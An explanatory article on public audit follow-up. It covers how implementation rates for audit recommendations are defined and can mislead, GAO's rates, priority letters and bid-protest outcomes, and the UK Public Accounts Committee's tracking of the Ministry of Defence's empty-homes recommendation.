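# Whether audit recommendations get implemented, and what public accounts committees add

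## Audit findings, recommendations and what counts as implementation

A public audit office, formally called a supreme audit institution, is independent of the government and examines how that government raises, spends and looks after public money. Examples are Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most audit offices publish their findings and advise the audited body on how to fix any problems. Whether anything changes then depends on the officials in charge, their ministers, and any members of the legislature who take an interest.

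*Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), a standard from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), divides audits into three main types. In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether a body's accounts follow the accounting rules and are free of material misstatement, and gives an opinion on them. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the body kept to the laws, budget resolutions and agreed terms that govern it. In a performance audit, the auditor examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness, meaning whether a programme keeps its costs down, gets a good return on them and achieves its purpose. A ministry can account for every pound of a job-training scheme and pass its financial audit even if the scheme gets nobody a job, a failure that only a performance audit would reveal.

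In a financial audit, the audited body presents its own statements and the auditor tests them. In a performance audit, the auditor normally chooses the subject and the criteria and does the measuring, so the audited body has more to dispute. Any audit can produce recommendations, but they are part of the stated aim of a performance audit, and most arguments about implementation concern performance audits.

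### From finding to closure

A finding is what the auditor concludes is wrong or at risk. Auditors usually build one by comparing a criterion with the actual condition and then working out cause and effect. The chapter headings of the *Performance Audit Handbook* (2025) from IDI, INTOSAI's training and development arm, follow this method. In an invented example, a ministry pays subsidies to farmers. Its rules require inspectors to visit one farm in twenty before it pays (the criterion), but they visited one in a hundred (the condition). The cause is that the ministry spread its inspectors evenly over the country although most claims come from two regions, and the effect is a large sum in overpayments.

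A recommendation is what the auditor, or a parliamentary committee, asks the audited body to do about a finding. Under INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2024), a recommendation should be practical, follow from the facts, deal with the cause of the problem, avoid truisms and leave management's own responsibilities alone. It should also go to the body that has both the responsibility and the competence to carry it out. "Assign inspectors according to the number of claims" would meet these criteria, but "Strengthen oversight of payments" would not, and a ministry could claim to have carried out the second after almost any change.

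Before publication, the audited body can comment on the draft, and the auditor must record why each comment did or did not lead to a change. In its formal response, the body may then agree to a recommendation, agree in part or refuse. An accepted recommendation is one the body has agreed to carry out but may not yet have implemented.

In follow-up, the auditor later examines what the audited body has done. INTOSAI lets the auditor decide which recommendations to follow up, whether to use a new audit or a simplified procedure, and what counts as a "reasonable period" to wait. Simplified procedures can rely heavily on the audited body's own account, so it matters whether a figure describes self-reported implementation, which the body declares, or verified implementation, which someone independent of the body has checked. A recommendation stays open until the audit office records it as implemented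 or withdraws it, for instance because the programme has ended.

### Why most audit offices cannot give orders

A direct sanction is a penalty that follows from the audit finding itself, such as a fine, a repayment order or a dismissal. Bad publicity and uncomfortable hearings are also consequences, but they occur only if someone else acts on the finding. INTOSAI notes that in some countries the audit office is a court whose judges have authority over the officials who handle public money, and it may issue binding decisions. Elsewhere, the office usually has the right to see records and publish its findings, but must rely on others for any further action.

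This is partly a matter of constitutional rank. In the Lima Declaration of 1977, reprinted in INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013), the world's audit offices affirmed that a government is not subordinate to its auditor. The same passage gives a second, better argument. The government is "fully and solely responsible for its acts and omissions" and cannot excuse itself by pointing to audit findings, unless the auditor delivered them as enforceable judgments. An auditor who could give orders would take over some of that responsibility. If the audit office ordered our ministry to move its inspectors and the overpayments continued, the ministry could say it had done as it was told, and the auditors would return the next year to examine their own decision. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 accordingly tells audit offices to stay out of managing the bodies they audit.

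Under the Lima text, an audit office that cannot issue enforceable judgments can approach the authority responsible for taking action and require the accountable party to accept responsibility. It should also report to parliament every year and publish the report, because wide discussion improves the chances of enforcement. The Mexico Declaration adds that offices should send their follow-up reports to the legislature, a committee or the audited body's board even when they have sanctions of their own. This suggests that audit offices do not see the legislature only as a substitute for powers they lack.

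Hedger and Blick of the Overseas Development Institute wrote *Enhancing accountability for the use of public sector resources* (2008) as a background paper for a conference of Commonwealth auditors general. They distinguish calling to account, which means requiring an explanation, from holding to account, which means imposing sanctions and requiring a remedy. An audit report does the first at most. In their view, the audit office relies on a parliamentary audience to turn its findings into effective pressure on government. In Britain and many countries that borrowed its institutions, that audience is a public accounts committee.

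### Public accounts committees

A public accounts committee (PAC) is a parliamentary committee that examines audit reports, questions officials about them and reports back to parliament. The British PAC is the model for most others. William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, moved its creation in the House of Commons on 8 April 1861, after an earlier committee had unanimously recommended it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said its purpose was to revise the accounts of public expenditure after the executive had finished examining them. The House agreed to the motion, and Hansard records no debate on it.

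The committee became a standing one, with nine members, in 1862. It had little to work with until the Exchequer and Audit Departments Act of 1866. According to the National Audit Office's *The early years*, the Act required every department to produce annual accounts and set up a Comptroller and Auditor General to audit them. This completed a cycle in which the Commons voted the money, the Comptroller released it, departments accounted for it, the Comptroller audited the accounts, and the committee considered the results. Other parliaments copied the idea quickly. The Parliament of Tasmania's *Examining the History of one of the Longest Established Public Accounts Committees* (2024) dates the colony's six-member committee to August 1862.

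The early committee's remit was narrower than its later reputation suggests. The 1861 motion mentions only "the Audited Accounts of the Public Expenditure", although PoliticsHome's anniversary article *As we look back on the PAC's remarkable history* (2021) gives the remit as the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of spending. The Comptroller and Auditor General gained an express power to report on value for money at his own discretion only with the National Audit Act of 1983. Whether a programme worked is more open to dispute than whether money went where parliament voted it, which a committee can often answer with a yes or a no.

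*Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)*, a section of Erskine May, the standard manual of British parliamentary procedure, describes how the committee now works. It has up to sixteen members. Its chair must belong to the Official Opposition, a former convention that is now a standing order. By convention, one member is a Treasury minister, who receives the agendas but does not attend meetings. The committee works mainly from National Audit Office reports and examines whether officials carry out policy efficiently, effectively and economically, not the merits of the policy. Its witnesses are normally departments' top civil servants, who as accounting officers answer personally for their department's spending. The Comptroller and Auditor General attends every meeting and can take part. After a hearing, the committee usually publishes a report with recommendations, and the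 government replies in a Treasury Minute. UK Parliament's *Public Accounts Committee* page listed 59 current inquiries in August 2026.

The standing order reproduced on UK Parliament's *Committee of Public Accounts* page lets the committee send for persons, papers and records, appoint advisers, travel and report. It does not let the committee order a department to do anything. The committee's hearings add to an audit report by making a named official explain in person to politicians, the most senior of whom has no reason to protect the government.

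Public accounts committees vary between countries. Hedger and Blick found that Australia's committee had a chair from the governing party and that India's met in private, while many others questioned witnesses in public. The process is much the same across the Westminster tradition. Dubrow (2020), in *A Critical Review of Public Accounts Committees*, a briefing for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, lists the steps as an audit, a report to parliament, hearings, a committee report, a government response within a set number of days, and follow-up on whether the audited body did what it was asked. Dubrow adds that committees in developing countries tend to leave follow-up to the audit office, which often lacks the capacity for it.

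### The implementation rate

How often does the audited body do what it was asked? The usual answer is an implementation rate, the share of a stated set of recommendations judged to be carried out by a stated date. It is a fraction:

implementation rate = recommendations judged carried out by the date ÷ recommendations in the set

The numerator and denominator of an implementation rate can each be defined in more than one way. Suppose an audit office makes 100 recommendations. The audited bodies accept 80 and report that they have carried out 60 of those. An independent checker confirms 45 of the 60. The office withdraws 5 of the unimplemented recommendations because events have made them irrelevant.

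| Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|
| 60 reported done ÷ 80 accepted | 75% |
| 60 reported done ÷ 100 made | 60% |
| 45 verified as done ÷ 95 not withdrawn | 47% |
| 45 verified as done ÷ 100 made | 45% |

All four figures are correct. A minister would presumably quote 75% and a critic of the government 45%, and a reader who saw only those percentages might think they described different governments.

The implementation rate depends partly on which recommendations are counted. Dividing by the accepted ones leaves out the 20 that the bodies refused, which are likely to include the ones they least wanted to carry out. A government could reach 100% by refusing everything difficult. Auditors can also raise the rate by withdrawing recommendations. If the office in the example withdrew another 15 on which there had been no progress, the rate would rise from 47% to 56% (45 out of 80) with no more recommendations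 implemented. The rate also depends on whose recommendations are counted, since an audit office and a parliamentary committee can each issue a set on the same subject. Every recommendation counts equally, whether it concerns a misprint in a form or the finances of the health service, so splitting a simple piece of advice into five parts will raise an office's rate.

The implementation rate also depends on when it is measured, because some reforms need a new law or a new computer system. If the bodies had finished only 20 of the 45 after one year, the rate at that date would be 20% of all recommendations made, and the later rise to 45% would not mean that they had become more diligent. Mixing old and new recommendations also distorts the rate. Adding 50 that the office issued last month to the 95 still standing would lower it from 47% to 31%, although the number implemented had not changed.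 A fair comparison over time follows each year's recommendations for the same number of years.

Partial action often happens and is harder to classify. If 10 of the 15 claims that failed the check concerned work that was under way but unfinished, counting them as implemented would raise the verified rate from 47% to 58%, and counting each as a half would raise it to 53%. Either may be reasonable, but "partly implemented" can also describe a body that has written a new inspection plan and not yet moved any inspectors.

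Who judges matters a great deal in the example, where the checker rejects one in four claims of implementation. Officials may honestly consider a recommendation done once they have issued new guidance, while the checker wants to see that staff follow it. The audit office also has some interest in the result. INTOSAI lists among the benefits of follow-up that it supplies performance indicators and can help demonstrate the audit office's value. An office whose success is measured by its implementation rate has some reason to close recommendations leniently or to make easy ones. In a real table, unlike in the example, "not verified" can mean either that the claim failed the check or that nobody checked it, because auditors may choose which recommendations to follow up.

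### Action, cause and cure

Even when every choice behind an implementation rate is spelled out, the rate doesn't separate three questions: whether the audited body took the action, whether the audit caused it, and whether the problem went away.

If the ministry in the farm subsidies example moved its inspectors and the auditors confirmed it, the recommendation counts as implemented. But the ministry may have already planned the move and mentioned it during the audit, in which case the auditors recommended something that was going to happen anyway. The implementation rate can also miss improvements that an audit caused. Officials who hear that an audit is coming may fix problems beforehand, leaving the auditors nothing to recommend. Measuring what an audit caused requires knowing what the ministry would have done without it, and the best approximation is a comparison with similar bodies that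 were not audited.

The overpayments may continue after the inspectors have moved, because farmers were misstating something that a visit does not reveal. They may also stop at a ministry that rejected the recommendation and found a better remedy, but its refusal will still lower the implementation rate. INTOSAI's standard directs follow-up to whether the audited body has "remedied the underlying situation", and states that this goes beyond implementing recommendations, but recommendations are much easier to count. A high rate is therefore decent evidence that officials respond to auditors, provided that someone independent did the checking, but rather weak evidence that audits improve government.

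Suppose a government hands a public investment fund to an autonomous fund manager, an AI system that makes and executes investment decisions without human approval of each one. An audit office then publishes a finding against the fund, with no direct sanction attached. Would the finding change how the system invests? Would it change the conduct of the board, the ministry and the legislature, which appoint and instruct the system and can replace it? Recommendations are supposed to go to whoever has the responsibility and the competence to carry them out, and in such a fund it is not obvious that the same party would have both.

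## The US Government Accountability Office and Congress

GAO has audited the US federal government for Congress since 1921. It belongs to the legislative branch, and its Comptroller General serves a 15-year term. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), work that Congress had requested or required by law took up 96% of GAO's audit resources. GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff that year and made 1,833 new recommendations.

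The United States has no public accounts committee. GAO worked for 43 full committees and 84 subcommittees in fiscal 2025, and any of them could hold a hearing on the results. Congress also has stronger tools than a British committee, because it can write a recommendation into law or give an agency less money than it requested. But no committee has the job of going through GAO's reports one by one and questioning the official responsible for each, so whether a finding gets a hearing depends on whether a committee chair wants to hold one.

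### How GAO closes a recommendation

GAO lists each public recommendation as open in an online database, and its staff update the status at least once a year, by 30 September. They must verify what the audited agency reports, and can do so by interviewing officials, reading documents, checking the agency's databases or asking its inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large federal agencies have. If the staff conclude that the agency has done what GAO asked, a senior executive on the audit team and then a central quality office review that judgment.

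GAO gives no credit for partial action, so an agency that has completed 90 percent of a reform counts the same as one that has done nothing. GAO calls its figures conservative for this reason.

GAO also keeps checking for years whether its recommendations have been implemented. In 2016 it reported that student borrowers, especially those in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching the call centres that handled their federal loans, and it recommended a minimum standard for opening hours. The Department of Education set one in October 2024. In October 2014 GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax expenditures (the revenue that government gives up through credits and deductions) in its inventory of federal programmes. The budget office did so in January 2025. GAO recorded both as benefits of its work in fiscal 2025, but both came too late to count toward its best-known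 figure, the share of recommendations implemented within four years.

### The 77 percent

By 30 September 2025, agencies had fully implemented 77% of the recommendations that GAO made in fiscal 2020. This was GAO's implementation rate for fiscal 2025, against a target of 80%.

This corresponds to the strictest fraction in the earlier table, which divides the number of recommendations verified as implemented by the number made, so it does not rise when agencies refuse recommendations or GAO withdraws them. However, GAO does the checking itself, and the result is one of its own performance measures.

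Until fiscal 2024, GAO gave agencies four years instead of five to implement its recommendations. It added the fifth year because agencies were still implementing recommendations then, which raised the implementation rate by an average of 4 percentage points, and because more of the problems it examines now involve several agencies. The change was reasonable, but the rates published before and after it are not directly comparable. The years in the second column below follow from GAO's definition.

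| Fiscal year reported | Recommendations made in | Years allowed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same fiscal 2020 recommendations, which GAO checked again after another year. The rise from 70% to 77% therefore does not by itself show that agencies became more responsive. Agencies did do better than usual in that year, though, as the rate rose 7 points, compared with a past average of 4.

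If the recommendations of 2016 to 2019 also gained the average 4 points in their fifth year, they reached between 79% and 81%, slightly more than the 77% for 2020. GAO kept its target at 80% when it gave agencies the extra year, which made the target easier to meet, but GAO still missed it. The decline is only a few points, and fiscal 2020 included the start of the pandemic, when agencies had other priorities.

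GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2026, published on 16 November 2026, puts that year's financial benefits at $62.5 billion. The announcement of the report (GAO, 2026) also lists 1,296 improvements to government operations, 47 appearances before congressional committees and 1,173 new recommendations. GAO made 36% fewer new recommendations than the year before. The announcement gives no implementation rate. If GAO keeps its five-year window, the rate for fiscal 2031 will be the share of those 1,173 recommendations that have been implemented.

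### The priority letters

Since 2015, GAO has also written to agency heads about the open recommendations it considers most important, such as those that could save large sums or end serious mismanagement. It sent 31 of these letters in fiscal 2025 and, for the first time, also wrote to the chief financial and information officers of some agencies.

Agencies' progress on these lists appears to be far below 77%. In August 2025 GAO highlighted three priority recommendations for NASA, on monitoring programme costs, assessing cybersecurity risks across the agency and using federal contracting data. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that NASA had implemented none of them by July 2026, and that GAO had added a fourth. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reports that the Office of the Director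 of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, implemented one of its 14 priority recommendations in about a year.

Yet NASA's five-year implementation rate is 72%, not far below the government-wide figure. An agency can have a high five-year rate and a low rate on priority recommendations because GAO draws the priority list from what agencies have not done. Suppose GAO makes 100 recommendations and agencies implement 77 within five years. GAO then writes to the agencies about the 10 most important of the remaining 23, and a year later they have implemented one. The five-year rate is 77% and the rate on the letters is 10%. The second rate is lower because the 77 easier or more welcome recommendations have already been implemented, not because agencies have become less cooperative.

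The two measures also cover different lengths of time, one year against five. GAO's own figures on older recommendations allow a fairer comparison. After four years, about 30 in every 100 recommendations are typically still unimplemented, and agencies implement about 4 of those, or 13%, in the fifth year. The true share is slightly higher, since GAO will have closed some of the 30 as no longer relevant. If each priority recommendation had a 13% chance of implementation in a given year, the intelligence office would have been expected to implement about two of its 14, and NASA would most likely have implemented none of its three. On these small numbers, recommendations with a letter to the head of the agency do about as well as old recommendations in general, so there is no sign that the letters help much. This is only weak evidence against the letters, because GAO may have chosen harder recommendations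 for them and some of those are fairly new.

The lists can also shrink without agencies implementing the recommendations. GAO's list for the intelligence office went from 14 to six in June 2026. The office had implemented only one recommendation, while GAO had taken the priority label off eight others and added one new recommendation.

*GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations* (Edwards, 2026) counted 507 open recommendations to the Department of Homeland Security in July 2026, 39 of them with priority status. GAO wants the department to simplify its disaster recovery programmes, which each have their own rules and timelines. It also reported that the public figures on immigration detention omit tens of thousands of people. Merging programmes is presumably slow even for a willing department, but publishing a fuller count is not obviously difficult. The priority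 lists therefore seem to mix recommendations that agencies cannot carry out quickly with ones they would prefer not to carry out, and a count of open recommendations does not separate the two.

### When Congress is the one that has not acted

When a problem needs a change in the law, GAO addresses its recommendation to Congress as a "matter for congressional consideration". According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026), it has raised more than 1,150 of these since 2000 and closed nearly 80%, including some closed because they were no longer relevant. On 9 April 2026, 277 were open.

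Congress had fully addressed 11 matters in the roughly 11 months since the previous count. At that pace it would need more than 20 years to clear the list, even if GAO never added to it. More than half of the open matters are over five years old. Members had introduced bills that would address 103 of them at least in part, but most bills never become law.

Congress took more than 17 years to act on one GAO recommendation. In January 2008 GAO asked Congress to make the health department consider cost more closely when approving state experiments with Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A July 2025 law requires the programme's chief actuary to certify that such experiments will not add to federal spending. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects this to save more than $3 billion over ten years.

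The oldest open matter dates from 2001, when GAO suggested that Congress commission an expert panel to study other ways of organising federal oversight of food safety. Congress would only have to ask for a study, not reorganise anything, but GAO found no bill in the last two Congresses that would request one.

Acting on other matters would cost somebody money. GAO has suggested several times that Congress cut or cap the subsidies that farmers receive for crop insurance, which could save a billion dollars or more. The largest single saving, $156.9 billion over ten years, would come from making Medicare, the insurance programme for older people, pay the same rate for a medical office visit wherever it takes place. Providers that now receive the higher rate would lose money, and Congress already knows why they might object.

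When Congress has to act on a recommendation, GAO can appeal beyond it only to voters, and few voters keep track of issues like the rules on Medicare office visits.

### Savings not yet made

GAO publishes estimates of what its open recommendations are worth. FedScoop's *GAO IDs up to $251 billion in cost savings across agencies* (2026) reported that GAO's annual review of duplicated and fragmented programmes estimated possible future savings of $132 billion to $251 billion. The Medicare change alone is worth more than the lower figure, so the lower figure cannot include it in full. The total must depend heavily on how GAO treats a few very large items.

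GAO has no dollar estimate for many of its recommendations. Of the 277 matters before Congress, GAO believes 53 could save money, and it has no estimate for 21 of those. It says that a large share of its recommendations bring benefits, such as better national security, that it cannot credibly quantify. GAO described the potential further benefits of open recommendations as "hundreds of billions" of dollars in its fiscal 2025 annual report, but as "tens of billions" in its fiscal 2026 summary. The estimates can show that large sums are at stake, but not much more.

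The review of duplicated programmes also produces a 77% figure, which matches the headline rate only by coincidence. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 agencies and Congress had fully or partly addressed 1,662 (77%) of the 2,148 recommendations and matters in that body of work since 2011, and had fully addressed 1,538 (72%). The 77% counts partial action, includes action by Congress and covers recommendations up to 15 years old. FedScoop, quoting a GAO director, described it as the share "implemented".

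### How GAO counts the savings it claims

For fiscal 2025 GAO claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits, about $68 for every dollar it cost. Its average over ten years was $116.

To claim a saving, staff must write what GAO calls an accomplishment report, generally within two fiscal years of the action. In it, they must show that the agency or Congress has substantially completed the action, and that there is a cause-and-effect relationship between GAO's work and the benefit. They can count up to five years of savings, after deducting the cost of making the change. The estimates come mostly from outside GAO, for example from the agency concerned or the Congressional Budget Office. GAO's central quality office approves claims of about $100 million or more, which made up over 99% of the total in fiscal 2025. Two more reviewers, both retired GAO staff whom it has rehired, also review claims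 of $500 million or more.

These are serious checks on the arithmetic, but it is harder to establish that GAO's work caused the savings. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building a new class of frigate before finishing the design, which had badly delayed the first six ships. That July it gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether buying a seventh in fiscal 2025 was feasible. In March 2025 Congress cut the Navy's request by the price of one ship, and GAO recorded a benefit of $1.037 billion. GAO's work very likely helped. But members of Congress could see for themselves that the six ships were late, and some might have voted against a seventh without reading the fact sheet. The Navy may also buy the ship later. An accomplishment report documents that GAO's work contributed to a decision, which is a lower standard than estimating what Congress would have done without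 it.

GAO argues that its total is too low because it leaves out benefits that it cannot trace to its own work. It probably does leave out many small improvements, but that does not mean its large claims are too low, and a few large claims make up much of the total. The five examples that GAO singles out for fiscal 2025 add up to about $28.6 billion, nearly half of that year's total.

In three of those five cases, GAO does not mention a recommendation. These are the frigate, a $4 billion saving that followed classified briefings on a secret weapons programme, and a $2 billion cut to defence funding that Congress based partly on GAO's review of the budget request. The implementation rate excludes all three. Some of GAO's influence seems to come from telling Congress that an agency is asking for too much while Congress is setting that agency's budget.

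### Why recommendations stay open

Congress passed the Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019 to make old recommendations harder to ignore. It requires agencies to list, in their annual budget justifications to Congress, the GAO and inspector general recommendations that have gone unimplemented for at least a year, with their status and the reasons. Legislators are meant to see what an agency has left undone while they consider its request for money. About three years later, *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that few agencies fully complied. The Act sets no penalty for an incomplete list, so in practice it depends on someone in Congress reading the lists and complaining about the gaps.

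Paul (2026), in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, looked for the conditions under which agencies do or do not act on recommendations. Kshemendra Paul is a retired federal executive who has worked on both sides of federal oversight, at the White House budget office and as an assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy. The Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit that campaigns against waste and fraud in public spending, published the paper in October 2026.

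Paul considers leadership the most important factor in whether agencies implement recommendations. Recommendations advance when an agency's leaders make them a priority, and stall when the leaders change or see oversight as an obstacle. Agencies also lack the resources to do everything auditors ask, so they favour recommendations that fit their existing plans. The recommendations most likely to be counted as implemented are therefore also the ones agencies would most likely have carried out without the audit.

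Paul also finds that attention from Congress, through hearings, legal requirements and conditions on funding, is a strong motivator, but that Congress has become less engaged with oversight. GAO's figures partly support this. Its senior executives testified 72 times in fiscal 2022, but 46 times in fiscal 2025 and 47 times in fiscal 2026, when its target was 90 a year. GAO attributes the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings. But 90% of full committees sent it requests in fiscal 2025, and members and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 hearings at which it did not testify. Committees still want GAO's reports, but they question it about them in public less often. The implementation rate slipped over roughly the same years, but so much else changed, including the pandemic, that this is weak evidence of a link.

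Paul's most useful conclusion for reading the statistics is that agencies sometimes formally accept recommendations they have no plan to implement. These recommendations stay open in the records for years, so refusals look like slow progress. Officials have good reason to do this, because agreeing avoids an argument with the auditors in the published report and ends the discussion until the next yearly check. The practice distorts acceptance rates most, and any implementation rate that counts only accepted recommendations will treat these refusals as delays. GAO's rate at least counts them as failures after five years.

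Some of the other reasons concern the auditors' own work. Findings often arrive too late for an agency to use, and recommendations that are vague or cover several deficiencies at once are hard to close. Oversight bodies also generally credit only full implementation, even when the problem will take many years to solve. Paul recommends regular contact, early briefings on draft findings and shorter, faster reports.

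Paul knows the system well and these conclusions are plausible, but they are the work of a think tank that advocates oversight reform and should carry less weight than a measured effect. Without numbers, they do not establish whether a change of leadership delays more recommendations than bad drafting does, or whether a hearing speeds up a reform by a month or a year. Finding out would require comparing similar recommendations that did and did not receive congressional attention.

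### Bid protests: advice that agencies follow

GAO also makes recommendations when it decides bid protests, and agencies respond to these very differently from its audit recommendations. A company can file a protest with GAO if it believes a federal agency broke the rules in awarding a contract. GAO's lawyers, not its auditors, decide the case. If they agree with the company, they sustain the protest and recommend a remedy, which the agency has no legal duty to follow.

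The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows only an interested party to protest, meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract, so a taxpayer who thinks the price is too high cannot. If a bidder protests before the award, the agency may not award the contract until the case is over. If a bidder protests after the award, generally within ten days, the agency must stop work on the contract. The agency can override either pause if a senior official states in writing why the contract cannot wait or, after an award, why going ahead is in the best interests of the United States.

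GAO must decide a protest within 100 days. If it sustains the protest, it recommends a specific remedy, such as evaluating the bids again, reopening the competition or ending the contract, and it can recommend that the agency pay the protesting company's legal costs. An agency that has not fully implemented the recommendation within 60 days must report that to GAO. GAO must then inform Congress, and the Act also requires it to list every such case in an annual report (GAO, 2025).

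National Law Review (2026) gives the figures from the report that GAO sent to Congress in November 2026.

| Fiscal year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases filed | 1,658 | 2,025 | 1,803 | 1,688 | 1,587 |
| Decided on the merits | 455 | 608 | 386 | 380 | 412 |
| Sustained | 59 | 188 | 61 | 53 | 43 |
| Share of merits decisions sustained | 13% | 31% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
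| Protesters who obtained some relief | 51% | 57% | 52% | 52% | 50% |

No agency failed to implement a GAO recommendation in fiscal 2026. GAO also met its deadline in every case, although it had to extend the deadline in 249 cases because a government funding lapse suspended its protest work for 43 days.

GAO sustained only 43 protests, a tenth of those it decided on the merits. Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that this is the lowest share in GAO's annual reports, which go back to fiscal 2001. But half of all protesters, which would be about 800 of the 1,600 cases GAO closed, obtained some relief, mostly because the agency decided to correct its procurement before GAO ruled. Agencies do not have to explain these corrections. Some must be admissions of error, while others may come from officials who think they did nothing wrong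 and want the case to end. Relief also does not mean that the protester won the contract, since a new evaluation can have the same winner.

The 43 sustained protests are a hard test of whether agencies comply with GAO. Agencies had already had the chance to correct their mistakes, so these were mainly cases they chose to defend. They followed GAO's recommendations in all 43.

Agencies have refused to follow GAO's recommendations in the past. In 2012 the Department of Veterans Affairs bought an emergency notification service without first checking whether it should reserve the contract for small businesses owned by veterans. One such business, Kingdomware Technologies, protested. GAO found that the department had broken the law, but the department read the law differently and declined to follow GAO's recommendation. Kingdomware went to court, and in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States*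 (2016) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled, in line with GAO's reading, that the department had to reserve contracts in this way. The dispute affected many contracts and took years to settle. The pause and the report to Congress had not persuaded the department to change its position.

### What makes the difference

Neither kind of recommendation is binding, so legal force cannot explain why agencies follow GAO's recommendations on protests much more reliably than those in its audits. They do so partly because protest recommendations require less of them. GAO's most common reasons for sustaining protests in fiscal 2026 included unreasonable technical evaluations. In one case, evaluators found several strengths and no weaknesses in a company's bid, yet the agency concluded that the company's approach offered no benefits. The agency can correct that error by evaluating the bid again. In an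 audit, GAO may recommend that the Department of Defense repair its financial management, which has been on GAO's list of high-risk problems since 1995. Pausing a contract would not make that repair quick.

But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because agencies are also slow to carry out simple audit recommendations. In September 2020 GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to a large disaster grant programme did not explain where and how to report suspected fraud. It recommended adding this, but the agency did not publish the updated guide until January 2025, more than four years later. It may have been waiting for the next edition. By contrast, a contracting office facing a protest has about 100 days, and its contract may be on hold throughout.

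That delay is probably the most important feature. In an ordinary audit, an agency that does nothing keeps its programme running as before, and the auditors have to follow up every year. In a protest, the delay gives the agency a reason to want the matter settled. The timing of the corrections supports this explanation, because most relief comes before GAO has recommended anything, and so before there is any refusal for it to report to Congress. The report to Congress can explain only why agencies give way at the end of the process, or why they settle earlier if they expect to have to give way then.

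Even so, the report to Congress probably puts more pressure on agencies in protests than similar publicity does elsewhere. The Department of Homeland Security has 507 open recommendations, so one more would hardly embarrass it. But if an agency refuses to follow a protest recommendation in a year when every other agency has complied, it would be the only one named in the report.

The losing bidder does several jobs that GAO otherwise has to do itself. It knows the procurement in detail, complains promptly, and notices if the agency has not carried out the remedy. It can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, whose judgments, unlike GAO's recommendations, bind the agency, and agencies know this when they consider whether to ignore GAO. Because protests combine all these features, the annual figures cannot show how much each contributes. The pause and the threat of a lawsuit would be hard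 to copy in ordinary audits, partly because they depend on someone with enough at stake to bring a case. When the disaster agency's guide left out the instructions on reporting fraud, the people who stood to lose were taxpayers in general, and none of them could have filed a protest.

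## The UK Public Accounts Committee and the Treasury's progress reports

A GAO report gets a public hearing only if a committee chair in Congress wants to hold one. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee routinely takes up most of the National Audit Office's value-for-money reports. Staddon (2015), in *The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons*, cites a 2009 count by Dunleavy and colleagues that put the share at 72%. Since 2012 the Treasury has also published regular progress reports, in which departments give their own account of what they have done about the committee's recommendations.

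### One recommendation over eight years

In 1996 the Ministry of Defence sold 999-year leases on 55,000 homes for service families to a private company, Annington Property, and rented them back. House prices then rose much faster than the ministry had predicted, and after 21 years the ministry was between £2.2 billion and £4.2 billion worse off than if it had kept the homes. The National Audit Office reported on the deal in January 2018, and the committee then published its own report.

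The committee called the number of empty homes "scandalous" during a national housing shortage and said that the ministry had made almost no progress in 20 years. It recommended that the ministry send it a plan and timetable by 30 November 2018 for cutting the share of empty homes to 10% or less within three years.

The government answers each committee report in a Treasury Minute, where it agrees or disagrees with each recommendation and gives a target date for those it accepts. It agreed to the recommendation on empty homes, and the ministry's original target was March 2022.

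The Ministry of Defence missed its original target date of March 2022. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025), published in December 2025, the ministry gave a new date of November 2026, four years and eight months later. Eleven earlier progress reports had covered the Annington deal. In September 2025, 8,926 of the ministry's 47,045 family homes (19%) were empty.

The ministry said it has to keep some homes free so that families can move around the estate, and that others were under repair. It blamed the rest on a past lack of funding or clear strategy. It had bought the estate back from Annington in January 2025 and published a housing strategy that November. But it set no percentage target for the new date, saying only that the number of empty homes would fall "over time". To cut the share of empty homes to 10% by that date, it would have had to fill or dispose of about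 4,200 homes in 14 months.

The recommendation literally asked only for a plan, so the ministry could have tried to close it years earlier by sending one. The ministry deserves some credit for leaving it open while the homes were still empty. The progress reports also gave the committee a figure to quote back at the ministry. However, missing the date had no set consequence, and the ministry chose the new date itself.

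### The accounting officer

Before it publishes a report, the committee usually questions the department's accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant. James Bowler, the Treasury's permanent secretary, explained the role at a hearing on 19 March 2026 (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Accounting officers prepare their organisation's accounts and sign them as individuals, not on behalf of the institution. The National Audit Office then audits the accounts. It audits about 400 sets a year, covering £1.1 trillion of spending. At a hearing, the accounting officer has to defend how the department carried out a policy, even if a minister chose it.

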